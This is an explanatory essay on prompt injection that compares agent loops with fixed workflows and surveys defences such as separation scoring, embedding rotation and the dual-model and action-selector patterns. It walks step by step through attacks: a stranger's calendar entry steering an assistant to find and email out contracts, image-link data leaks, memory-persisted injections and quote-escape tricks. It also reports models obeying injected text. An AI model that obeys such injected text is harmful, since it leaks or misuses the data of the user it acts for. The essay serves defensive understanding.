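# Prompt injection and the choice between model-controlled and code-controlled software

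## Who decides the next step in a program that uses a language model

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model, a program that produces a likely continuation of a given text. The attacker gets text containing instructions into the model's input, and the model follows them instead of the developer's or user's instructions. The harm depends on what the software lets the model decide. If the software only displays the model's answer, the user gets a bad answer. If the model also chooses the program's next action, the attacker can choose that action, such as making a payment, deleting data, or sending an email in the user's name.

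*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of building an assistant that has access to a person's email and calendar, using the request "send today's schedule to my boss" as an example. Suppose one of today's entries began as an invitation from a stranger, so the stranger wrote its text.

### The context window

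Language models work on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. A model's context window is the set of tokens it can draw on when it produces the next one. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page in the documentation for its Claude models, lists the window's contents: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the definitions of the available tools, every message so far (including documents and tool results), and the model's own output. Each turn adds tokens, and a calendar entry the model read at the start is still in the window ten steps later unless the program trims or summarises the history.

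OpenAI's guide to harmony, the message format for its gpt-oss models, shows the arrangement token by token. Software turns the whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens. Marker tokens open and close each message, and a header gives its role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the model writes a request to call a weather function. The program runs the function, appends the result (20 degrees and sunny) as a tool message, and feeds the entire sequence to the model again.

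A message's role determines its priority when instructions conflict. System messages come first, then developer, user, assistant and tool messages, in that order. A stranger's calendar entry would arrive in a tool message. But the model itself has to apply the ranking. No separate code stops a sentence in a tool message from affecting the tokens that come after it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection. Attackers used to type database commands into web form fields, and the database ran them. Parameterised queries solved this by ensuring that the database engine never interprets a field's contents as a command. A prompt has no such separation between instructions and data, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. From this,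 he argues that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was.

### Tool calls and the agent loop

A model only produces text, so it cannot send an email itself. Instead, it can make a tool call: it writes the name of a function and the arguments for it in an agreed format, and the surrounding program runs the function. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Ordinary code therefore always receives the request before acting on it. This code is deterministic, meaning that it does the same thing every time it gets the same input, and a developer can write it to refuse a call.

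When the model requests a web search, web page retrieval or one of a few other tools, Anthropic's servers run the operation instead of the developer's code. They may run several operations in a row before returning anything to the developer's program. By then the model has usually read the pages and acted on them, and the developer's code has had no chance to intervene.

In an agent loop, the program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model responds with one or more tool calls, and the program runs them and sends back everything so far with the results added. The loop repeats until the model stops making tool calls, though developers often cap the number of rounds. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

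The alternative is a workflow, a program in which a developer has fixed the steps in code and only some of those steps call a model. Anthropic's engineering post *Building effective agents* (December 2024) makes the same distinction between workflows, which follow predefined code paths, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use.

### Whose text the model reads

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the usual division between trusted and untrusted text. The prompt is trusted because the system's designers wrote it, while the data is untrusted because it comes from outside, in retrieved documents, web pages and the results of tool calls. In the paper's example, a recruitment tool asks a model to assess a CV to which the candidate has added a line telling the model to rank this candidate best. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting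 Secure AI Agents*, also count the user's prompt as trusted and assume that an attacker controls part of everything else.

Text is untrusted if an outsider could have written it, whether or not it is hostile. Most invitations from strangers are harmless. A single tool result can mix trusted and untrusted text, as when the calendar returns the user's own notes together with the stranger's entry.

An attacker can type a prompt injection directly to the model, or inject it indirectly by leaving text where the system will pick it up. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind a few months after prompt injection got its name, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat among other systems. The paper lists several routes for the text, including a public web page that a search will return, a code repository that a programming assistant reads,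 and an email that an assistant processes. A user may also paste text from an attacker's page into the chat, which falls somewhere between the two kinds because the user enters the text but the attacker wrote it. Greshake and colleagues liken processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because the text can control whether and how the application calls other functions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use one name for both kinds, but their case studies show that the likely attacker depends on the application. An email assistant acts with its user's privileges, so the user gains nothing by attacking it, while a stranger might gain a great deal. A shop's chatbot reads mostly the company's own documents, so the more likely attacker is a customer who tries to get it to offer a large discount.

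### One request, two programs

Here is the calendar assistant as an agent loop, in simplified code:

```
1  context = [developer_instructions, user_request]
2  while True:
3      step = model(context)          # the model picks the next step HERE
4      if step.is_final_answer: break
5      result = run(step)             # read calendar, search mail, send mail...
6      context = context + [step, result]
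```

And here it is as a workflow, adapted from a three-line program in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues:

```
1  events = calendar.read(today)
2  text = model("Format this as a schedule", events)
3  email.write(text, "john.doe@company.com")   # the programmer picked this step
```

In the agent loop, the model makes every decision at line 3. On the first pass, the context holds only the developer's instructions and the user's request, and the model returns a request to read the calendar. Line 6 then adds the calendar entries to the context. On the second pass, the context includes text from the developer, the user, the model and the stranger. Suppose the stranger's entry tells the assistant to search the mailbox for something confidential and send it to another address. If the model follows this instruction, line 5 runs the search and, on the next pass, sends the email. This is not a bug in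 the ordinary sense, because the program's author intended line 5 to run whatever line 3 returns. A model may well ignore the entry, but nothing else in this program would prevent the search or the email. David C advises designers of such systems to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

In the workflow, the programmer fixed the order of the steps before the stranger's entry existed, and no line lets a model pick the next one. The model in line 2 also reads the entry and may be misled by it just as easily, but it can only return text, which line 3 sends only to John Doe.

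Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, including which branch it takes and when it stops. Data flow is the path values take between steps. The stranger's words can affect both in the agent loop, but only the data in the workflow. The workflow therefore has control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted text cannot add, remove or reorder its steps beyond what the plan allows.

That guarantee doesn't stop the stranger from changing the body of the email, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, so John Doe might receive a false schedule, or a request in his colleague's name to approve something he should refuse. The fixed address in line 3 also provides much of the protection. If the programmer had let the model find the boss's address in the calendar text, the stranger might have redirected the email without changing the sequence of steps. The same paper describes a more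 serious case, in which an assistant commits in advance to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

In the paper's version, a model, not a person, writes the three lines after reading the user's request and before anything reads the calendar. The stranger still cannot change the steps, because they are fixed before the program reads the entry.

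### Five degrees of model control

Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, from the documentation of its smolagents library, treats agency as a continuous spectrum and grades programs by how much the model's output affects their flow. At the lowest level, the output has no effect, as when a program only prints the model's answer. At successively higher levels, the output determines which branch of an if/else statement runs, which function runs and with what arguments, and whether a loop continues. At the highest level, the model starts other agents or writes code that defines new tools.

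This scale omits what the model has read by the time it chooses, which matters for security. A model that writes a whole plan from the user's request controls far more of the program than a model that sets a switch. But an outsider may have less influence over which steps run in the first case, because none of the outsider's text is in the context window when the model writes the plan. The five degrees below account for both how much the model controls and what it has read.

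| What the model's output does | One-line example | What untrusted text can change |
|---|---|---|
| The program only displays it | `show(model("Summarise this", web_page))` | What the person reads |
| It fills a field | `email.write(model("Format this", events), boss)` | The contents of the field |
| It picks a branch from a fixed list | `refund_form() if model("Refund? yes/no", message) == "yes" else help_page()` | Which of the listed branches runs |
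| It sets out a plan before the model reads anything from outside | `plan = model(user_request); run(plan)` | Values inside the steps, but not which steps the plan allows |
| It picks every next step after the model has read everything | `while not finished: context += run(model(context))` | Every later step, and the values in it |

Displaying a model's output is usually harmless, but it can be a consequential action if the chat window loads images automatically. Injected instructions can make the model put private data in an image's web address, and the window sends that data to the attacker when it fetches the image. This flaw has affected real products.

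How much an attacker can do through a field depends largely on what the field can hold. An email body can hold any text, while a yes-or-no answer holds almost no information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base a design on this limit. To collect a month's invoices, the program gives each file to a separate model call, which may answer only whether the file is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by sending a real one.

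A program can similarly limit the model to choosing from a fixed list of actions. The paper's example is a customer-service bot that can fetch a link to the last order or point to the password or payment settings. The paper compares the model's part to a switch statement, which programmers use to select one of several prepared cases. The worst an attacker can do is trigger the worst item on the list, so a developer can judge the risk in advance by reading the list.

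Most of the separated designs researchers have proposed since 2023 start from the fourth degree. In these designs, one model, the planner, decides the steps and never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools and no control over the steps. The agent loop is the fifth degree.

Developers still have a reason to build at the fifth degree. Hugging Face describes a website that sells surfing trips. If every customer wants either to look something up or to talk to sales, the developer should code both paths and leave the model out of the decision. But no prepared path fits a customer who can come on Monday, has forgotten a passport, may be delayed until Wednesday, and asks whether a Tuesday surf with cancellation insurance is possible. Hugging Face says most real-life tasks are like this, but gives no figures to support the claim. Anthropic recommends the simplest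 design that works, and reserves agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. It also calls agents ideal for "trusted environments", which excludes a mailbox open to strangers.

Researchers disagree about how much a program loses by following a fixed plan. Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argue that such plans break on harmless surprises, such as a missing software package or a discontinued interface. A general-purpose agent therefore has to replan as it works, which lets untrusted text back into the choice of steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email and calendar assistant should very rarely need untrusted data to determine the choice and order of its actions, so it loses little if these are fixed in advance. But they say the plan must be flexible enough to handle a request such as "notify my regular collaborators", where neither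 the number of emails nor the recipients are known at the start. The two groups disagree partly because they are considering different kinds of software.

Two questions remain: why an outsider can still hijack the first program even though developers know of the danger and train their models to resist it, and how much of the software people want could be built like the second.

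## 2022 and 2023: Prompt injection is named, and models are put in charge of tools

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, who was testing the limits of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, asked it to translate a text from English into French. The text contained a sentence telling the model to ignore the request and write a taunt instead, and GPT-3 wrote the taunt. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, and told it not to follow them. GPT-3 still wrote the taunt.

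The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He pointed out that companies were already selling software that built its prompts by joining a fixed instruction from the developer to whatever the user typed. Any of these programs could fail the way Goodside's translator had.

Within days, users attacked a Twitter bot from the recruitment startup remoteli.io, which used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. They got the bot to reveal its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. They also got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The damage was limited because the bot could only post replies. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew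 how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

Many people now use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules, for instance to get a recipe for napalm. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes the two because a developer who confuses them may conclude that prompt injection does no more than embarrass the model's vendor. He uses the term for the problem of mixing trusted and untrusted text, where the victim is usually the user.

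### Models begin to choose actions

The Twitter bot's program posted every output. Over the following months, researchers and hobbyists began to use the output to determine what the program did. ReAct, a prompting method from October 2022, has the model alternate between written reasoning and actions. The model writes out what it needs to know, names an action such as a search, receives the result as an "observation", and continues from there. This is the agent loop, and the observation is the tool result. Toolformer, from early 2023, trained the model to infer which function to call, when, and with what arguments. That spring, the open-source project Auto-GPT was advertised as a program that could prompt itself until it had completed a task.

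Greshake and colleagues tested what an outsider could do to such programs. They attacked Bing Chat and also built their own assistant, which could search the web, open a web address, read and send email, look up contacts, and store notes for later sessions. They used ReAct prompting when the assistant ran on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, but with GPT-4 a description of each tool was enough. The assistant's tools returned prepared content, so no attack on it reached a real system.

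In one demonstration, the assistant read a malicious email, looked up the user's contacts, and forwarded the email to them, where it could take over the next assistant that read it. In another, the hijacked assistant fetched new instructions from the attacker's server before answering each request. In a third, the assistant saved part of the attack in its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, and then the attack took control again.

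Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible in 2023, but did not measure how often they succeeded. They report that their attack texts often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes left in, but that some attacks were fragile. Telling Bing Chat not to search worked often but not consistently, and text hidden in code comments had much less effect on a programming assistant when it was part of a larger program.

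### From calendar entry to tool call

The calendar assistant has much the same tools as the one Greshake and colleagues built. Suppose the notes field of the stranger's invitation asks whoever handles the calendar to find the user's contracts and send them to an outside address. If the model complies, the loop runs like this:

| Pass | Text added to the context since the last pass | What the model writes | What the program does |
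|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's instructions, the list of tools, the user's request | A request to read today's calendar | Reads the calendar with the user's login |
| 2 | Today's entries, including the stranger's | A request to search the mailbox for contracts | Runs the search with the user's login |
| 3 | The contracts | A request to email them to the outside address | Sends them from the user's account |
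| 4 | Confirmation that the email has gone | A request to email the schedule to the boss | Sends the schedule |
| 5 | Confirmation that the email has gone | A report that the boss has the schedule | Shows the report and stops |

The change happens in pass 2. At the start of that pass the stranger's sentence is a piece of text inside a tool result. A request to email the boss would be one plausible continuation, and a request to search the mailbox is another, because the context now contains a sentence asking for it. Once the model has written the second, the program receives something like this:

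```
search_mail(query="contract")
```

The request has a function name and an argument but no field recording which sentence prompted it, so the program cannot distinguish it from a search the user wanted. In pass 3, the outside address that the stranger typed into a calendar invitation becomes the recipient of an email. The user sees only the report in pass 5, and the report is true.

### Four conditions

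The path from the stranger's sentence to the stolen contracts depends on four facts about the system:

1. Instructions and data share one sequence of tokens.
2. Developers have trained the model to follow instructions.
3. The model's output selects the program's next action.
4. That action carries the user's authority.

Together they make the attack possible but not certain, since the model may ignore the sentence. If a designer removes any one of them, this theft fails, but the stranger keeps some influence in every case.

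Even if the calendar entries reached the model through a separate channel, where nothing could act as an instruction, the stranger could still lie in them. A false entry that moves a meeting from ten to eleven would put the wrong time in the boss's schedule, because the assistant has to rely on what it finds in the calendar.

A designer could instead replace the general instruction-following model with one trained for a single job, such as extracting titles and times from calendar entries. That model would process the stranger's request as more text to extract from. A carefully worded entry might still cause a wrong extraction, and the user could no longer ask the assistant for anything else. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) recommends this trade-off for some uses. He suggests that a narrow vision model that reads number plates may suit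 a traffic camera better than a general model, because someone could hold up a sign telling the general model to ignore a plate.

If the model can't choose the next action, the system is a workflow, and the stranger can change only the wording of one email to one person. Willison's 2023 dual-model proposal and the designs that followed it focus on this condition.

The last option leaves the model in charge but limits what its actions can do. If the program's login only allows it to read today's calendar and write to the boss, the mailbox search fails whatever the model writes. The stranger can still make the assistant send the boss nonsense, or nothing. The remoteli.io bot shows how much this limit matters. Its model received instructions and strangers' text in one sequence and followed the strangers' instructions, but the program could only post from the startup's own account, so the result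 was an embarrassing tweet.

In June 2025, Willison warned users of such systems against giving one agent the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can fetch the user's data and send it to an attacker. The calendar assistant has all three, and so did a server that connected agents to the code-hosting site GitHub. The server could read private code as well as public reports that anyone could file, and it could publish changes where an outsider could see them.

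The trifecta is easier to apply than the four conditions, because a user can check a list of tools without knowing how the model works. It is also narrower, since it covers only data theft. An assistant with no outside communication could not leak the contracts, but a hostile entry could still cause it to delete them. The trifecta is broader in one respect, because automatically loaded images count as outside communication even in a chat program that only displays the model's answer. Willison lists more than a dozen products with similar leaks between 2023 and 2025, and says that vendors usually fixed them by closing the outgoing channel. The model could still be misled after such a fix. Willison was still applying the label in 2026, to products that included OpenAI's ChatGPT Work.

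### Older forms of the problem

Programs were misusing their authority on behalf of outsiders long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a company that let its customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one of them chose the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write to that file, even though the customer did not.

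The compiler was a deputy acting for two parties, and it used authority from one to carry out a request from the other. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants permission to use it. The customer would then have had to give the compiler permission to write to the file, which the customer did not have.

The calendar assistant is a deputy in the same position, because it holds the user's login and takes requests from whoever wrote the text. The compiler's steps were fixed in code, but a file name from outside was enough to make it misuse its access. A calendar workflow has the same flaw if it takes the recipient's address from a calendar entry. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to an agent loop, because it requires the program to identify whose request it is carrying out, and a tool call does not include that information.

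SQL injection is a closer relative, because there too the outsider's text turns into a command. Here a hotel's website looks up a guest's booking, first in the vulnerable way and then with a parameterised query:

```
# vulnerable: joins the visitor's text to the command
q = "select * from bookings where guest = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(q)

# repaired: the command is complete before the visitor's text arrives
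q = "select * from bookings where guest = ?"
db.execute(q, [name])
```

In the first version, a visitor can type a quotation mark that ends the name early, followed by a command to delete the table. The database receives a single string, with nothing to mark which part the visitor wrote.

The second version works because SQL has a formal grammar, a complete set of rules for which strings are valid commands and what part each symbol plays. Under those rules, the question mark can only stand for a single value. The database works out the command's structure with the question mark still in place, then fills in the visitor's text, so command words in that text have no effect. The database searches for a guest whose name matches the entire text and finds none.

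There is no point in a prompt after which text can no longer act as a command, because any sentence can influence every later token. English also has no rule for telling from a sentence's form whether to carry it out. "Please send the contract to Anna" is an instruction if the user types it, but a fact to report if it appears in an email the user wants summarised. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the email requests, it is an instruction again. How the assistant should treat the sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, neither of which a grammar can determine.

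In 2022, Willison first hoped for a parameterised prompt, with one parameter for the instruction and others for named blocks of data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted an instruction and an input separately, and that text in the input could still take over the model. Goodside tried putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, in a format that programmers use for data, but Brian Mastenbrook soon got past this with text that imitated the end of the quotation and the start of a new task. A SQL database always treats correctly quoted text as data, whereas a language model processes quotation marks as more tokens and may ignore them. By April 2023, Willison thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the existing design of language models.

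Schneier finds the same fault in the telephone network of the 1960s. AT&T carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone, even with a plastic whistle from a cereal box, could make free calls. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the fraud ended only when a new signalling system in the 1980s moved the commands to a channel that callers could not reach. Schneier doubts that language models can do the same soon, because people want the data to affect what the model does. Reading a document doesn't change the model's weights, but it does change the context for every later token, and without that the model could not summarise the document or answer questions about it. He does expect that some researcher will one day separate the data from the commands.

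### Repairing the model itself

Code outside the model can prevent it from choosing actions or using the user's authority. But the model also reads instructions and data in a single sequence and is trained to follow instructions, so a repair to the model itself would have to change how it treats what it reads. Judging such a repair requires measuring how well a model keeps instructions and data apart.

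Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, supplied a definition. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*. They then take a probe *x*, a short extra task unrelated to either, and place it first with the data and then with the instruction. The separation score is the average difference between the model's two responses:

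sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

D measures how much two probability distributions over outputs differ, and E is the average over many combinations of *s*, *d* and *x*. A model that just joins its two inputs together scores zero because it behaves the same way in both cases, while one that performs tasks only when they arrive as instructions scores high.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because there are too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear otherwise. In one case, the model has to judge whether a passage about a failed product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. To get the practical score, the researchers take the probes that the model answers when they are in the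 instruction, and calculate the share it does not answer when they are in the data. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 probes in the instruction, and does not answer 600 of those 800 when they are in the data, its separation score is 75%. Its utility score, the share of probes it answers when they are in the instruction, is 80%.

The dataset, SEP, has 9,160 such cases. With no special precautions, nine models scored between 13.3% (Microsoft's Phi-3) and 73.2% (Google's Gemma-2B), so even the best model carried out more than a quarter of the tasks it should have treated as data. Larger and newer models did no better than smaller and older ones in the same family, and often did worse. Zverev and colleagues suspect that the stronger models are better at doing two tasks at once and so do both.

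They then tried three remedies. For the seven models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the averages were:

| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| The best of several prompts telling the model what to treat as data | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| A string of tokens that an algorithm found by trial | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training to ignore probes in the data | 95.5% | 50.0% |

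Further training nearly closed the gap, but the models also stopped doing many tasks they should have done. GPT-4 was the exception, as a well-chosen prompt raised its separation from 20.8% to 95.3% and also raised its utility. Zverev and colleagues treat this result with caution because GPT-4 had helped to write the dataset. Even with that prompt, GPT-4 answered hundreds of probes it should have ignored.

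A low score does not mean that attacks would succeed equally often, because the probes are harmless questions and the experiment put the data where a user's message normally goes, a place where developers train models to be helpful. *SecOPD* (2026), a later paper on a trained defence, notes that matching single words can also mislead, since the word may be part of a longer one or the model may quote the probe without acting on it. But harmless text can have real effects even when nobody is attacking. Zverev and colleagues asked a Phi-3 model to summarise some emails in a simulated email program. One email, from a co-worker, asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model produced a call to send the confirmation, although the developer's instructions had forbidden this.

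These scores describe models from 2024 and earlier. A follow-up, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), used somewhat newer ones, all small open models such as Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried to repair the shared sequence directly. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "send" normally gets the same list whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email. ASIDE gives data tokens a different embedding by grouping the numbers in pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The surrounding program decides which tokens are data according to where they came from, so an attacker cannot change a token's status by typing a marker.

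After ordinary training with no examples of attacks, models with the rotation had separation scores 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than the same models without it, with little loss of utility. Resistance to actual injections improved less. On two sets of attacks from the StruQ test, the average success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. On two sets from the BIPIA test, it fell from 14.7% to 4.9% and from 15.3% to 8.8%. The rotation makes data tokens distinguishable in every later layer of the model, but it doesn't ensure that those layers process them as data.

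Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint from June, claim to prove that no repair of the usual kind can be perfect. They consider a model's control decisions: whether to refuse, which tools to call, where to route a request, and what to write to memory. They require that these decisions depend only on the meaning of the untrusted text, never on its encoding. For trusted instructions *s* and two untrusted texts *u* and *u′* with the same meaning,

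*u* ≡ *u′* implies Control(*s*, *u*) = Control(*s*, *u′*).

Rewriting the stranger's entry in another alphabet, for example, or adding a meaningless string to it, must not change which tools the model calls. Their theorem holds that no mechanism working only inside the shared pipeline can guarantee this for all inputs. It rests on three claims:

- The model cannot always recover where a piece of text came from. The best possible classifier errs at a rate of ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the model's internal representations of trusted and untrusted text. TV runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. At 0.9 the error rate is 5%.
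- Untrusted text enters the computation that produces the control decisions. It has to, or the model could not use the text at all.
- Training covers a finite number of phrasings, while the ways of expressing one meaning are unlimited. Correct behaviour on the phrasings in the training data does not guarantee correct behaviour on the others.

The first claim is weaker than it looks because it rests partly on an assumption. Single tokens clearly overlap, since "the" has the same embedding everywhere. But control decisions depend on later representations, which also reflect position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap too. They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. The two kinds of text were easiest to tell apart in an early layer and became more alike again towards the output, and Pant and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the two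 never fully separated. Their statistic measures how much two distributions differ, but does not by itself give the error rate of the best classifier.

The theorem also does not apply to a model with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, to one whose attention mechanism blocks untrusted text from reaching control decisions, or to a system in which something outside the model authorises the tool calls. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for. The StruQ results show that a model with such a separation at its input can still follow more than a quarter of the injected instructions.

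The proof shows that finite training cannot certify a model's behaviour on phrasings outside the training data. The model may still behave correctly on them, so the proof does not establish that every such model is open to at least one successful attack. Its last step nevertheless moves from "cannot guarantee" to the claim that the required equation "fails" for some pair of texts, which nothing earlier in the proof supports. The property is also not quite the one that matters to the user. An assistant that obeyed the stranger's entry in every possible phrasing would satisfy it, because its decisions would depend only on meaning.

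Researchers know from experiments that successful attacks exist. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found meaningless strings that, when added to a harmful request, made several models comply instead of refusing. The theorem does not estimate how often attacks succeed or how hard they are to find, and it would apply equally to a model that fell for one text in ten and a model that fell for one in ten billion. Pant and colleagues tried five known attack techniques on two small models, and both models refused all five. The attacks changed the length and wording of the answers, but Pant and colleagues say this does not violate the property as they define it.

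### Whether a model need only be as reliable as a person

If the theorem rules out only a guarantee, a developer may reply that human assistants come with no guarantee either. A reader commenting on Schneier's essay argued that people trust assistants whom a stranger could trick, and that technology only has to seem nearly as good as a person doing the same job. Schneier agreed that both will make mistakes, but replied that the kinds of mistakes matter as well as their number. People have thousands of years of experience with human assistants' mistakes and very little with those of AI assistants.

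Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan returned to the comparison in January 2026 in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, where they use "prompt injection" in its broader sense, which includes jailbreaking. They ask why a drive-through worker would not hand over the contents of the till to a customer who asked for them along with a burger. Their answer is that workers have instincts about risk, know the norms of the job, and have procedures for unusual requests. When something feels wrong, workers stop and ask the manager, whereas a language model tends to go ahead. Schneier and Raghavan concede that people fall for tricks too, citing a man who posed as a police officer on the telephone and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. They also concede that nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes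 from training, or whether an immune model is possible.

The comparison with people leaves out how many chances an attacker gets. Suppose a model falls for 1% of hostile texts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one attempt works is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A secretary would become suspicious long before the 300th call from the same person, but a program that starts each session with an empty context has no memory of earlier attempts. Millions of users may also rely on the same model, and a text that works on one copy may work on many, whereas a confidence trickster has to deceive people one at a time. This is why Willison dismisses products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

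Reliability may still be enough where each failure does little harm or an attacker gets few attempts. A false line in a private summary does less harm than a stolen contract, and a shop can accept an occasional unjustified refund as it accepts some shoplifting. The acceptable error rate for the calendar assistant therefore depends on its tools. A rate of 1% may be tolerable if the assistant can only write to the boss. If it can read the whole mailbox and write to anyone, an attacker who keeps trying will probably get the contracts at that same rate.

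Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, applies the strict standard: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." He and Raghavan write that an agent can have only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure. For the drive-through, they would give up smart and use a system that handles only the language of ordering food and passes every other request to a manager.

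## 2023 to 2025: Designs that keep outside text away from the decision

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, assumed that nobody would soon fix the model's vulnerability to prompt injection, and asked what kind of assistant developers could safely build despite it. He wanted to tell an assistant to update his to-do list from a colleague's latest email, without letting strangers delete his mailbox by emailing him. The best defence available in April 2023 was to ask the user to approve each action. Willison expected this to fail because people want an assistant to spare them tedium and would soon click "OK" on everything.

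### Two models with a program between them

Willison calls the planner the privileged model and gives it access to the tools. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and he expects that it might "go rogue at any moment". The controller is ordinary code that sits between the two models. It runs the tools, stores the results and controls what each model sees.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner writes three commands, one at a time:

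```
$VAR1 = fetch_latest_emails(1)
$VAR2 = quarantined_model("Summarise this: $VAR1")
display("Your latest email, summarised: $VAR2")
```

After the first command, the controller fetches the email and stores it as $VAR1. The planner has this name but never receives the email. After the second command, the controller replaces $VAR1 with the email's text and sends the whole prompt to the quarantined model. It stores the answer as $VAR2 and sends the planner only a notice that the summary is ready. After the third command, the controller replaces $VAR2 with the summary and shows the result to the user.

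The planner still picks each step in a loop, like the model in the calendar assistant. But this loop adds only variable names and short notices to the planner's context, whereas the calendar assistant's loop added the stranger's words. If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model may well follow it, but that model can only write text, so the user sees a strange summary.

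Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of the permitted words and then pass it to the planner. An attacker might still get an email put in the wrong category, but cannot use the answer to send the planner a new instruction.

Willison also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would defeat its protection. The risk grows when developers chain prompts together, because one model's output can carry an injection into the next. The design also treats whatever the user types as trusted, including text copied from an attacker's page. The quarantined model's text still reaches the user and might persuade them to paste encoded private data into the attacker's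 website, so Willison wanted strict limits on links and images as well as on tools.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a further flaw, which Willison acknowledged. Given the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting", the planner might have the quarantined model find Bob's address in the meeting notes, store it as a variable, and email the document to the address in that variable. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The planner never reads the variable, so it cannot detect the substitution, and the planned steps send the document to the attacker.

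An attacker may not even need to change an address to steal data. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to analyse a plan that replies to an attacker's email. The plan reads the user's private notes and the email, asks the quarantined model for a reply based on both, and sends it. Dongol compares this system with a reference version that runs the same plan but whose model never obeys untrusted text. He calls the system secure if it leaks nothing beyond what the reference version leaks. The system fails this test because the reference version's reply depends only on the email, while a hijacked model can copy the notes into the reply. The attack changes only the content of a planned tool call. In Dongol's model, the quarantined model receives only what is in each query, so a plan that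 left the notes out of the query would have kept them safe.

### The 2025 catalogue

In June 2025 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from universities and companies including IBM and Google, collected six designs of this kind. In all six, once a model has read untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. At a minimum, the model must have no tools that could damage the system or reveal its secrets. Its output must not cause harm later either, for example through a link that leaks data or text that misleads another agent.

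Willison, reviewing the catalogue, likewise assumes that an attacker who gets any text into a prompt controls everything the model then writes, including its tool calls.

#### Action selection

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one or more prepared tool calls and never sees the results. The customer-service bot with its short list of links works this way. An injection in a tool result has no effect, because no model reads it. A developer can make the pattern more flexible by leaving gaps for the model to fill, such as a product name in a prepared database query. But whoever controls the request can then influence those values too.

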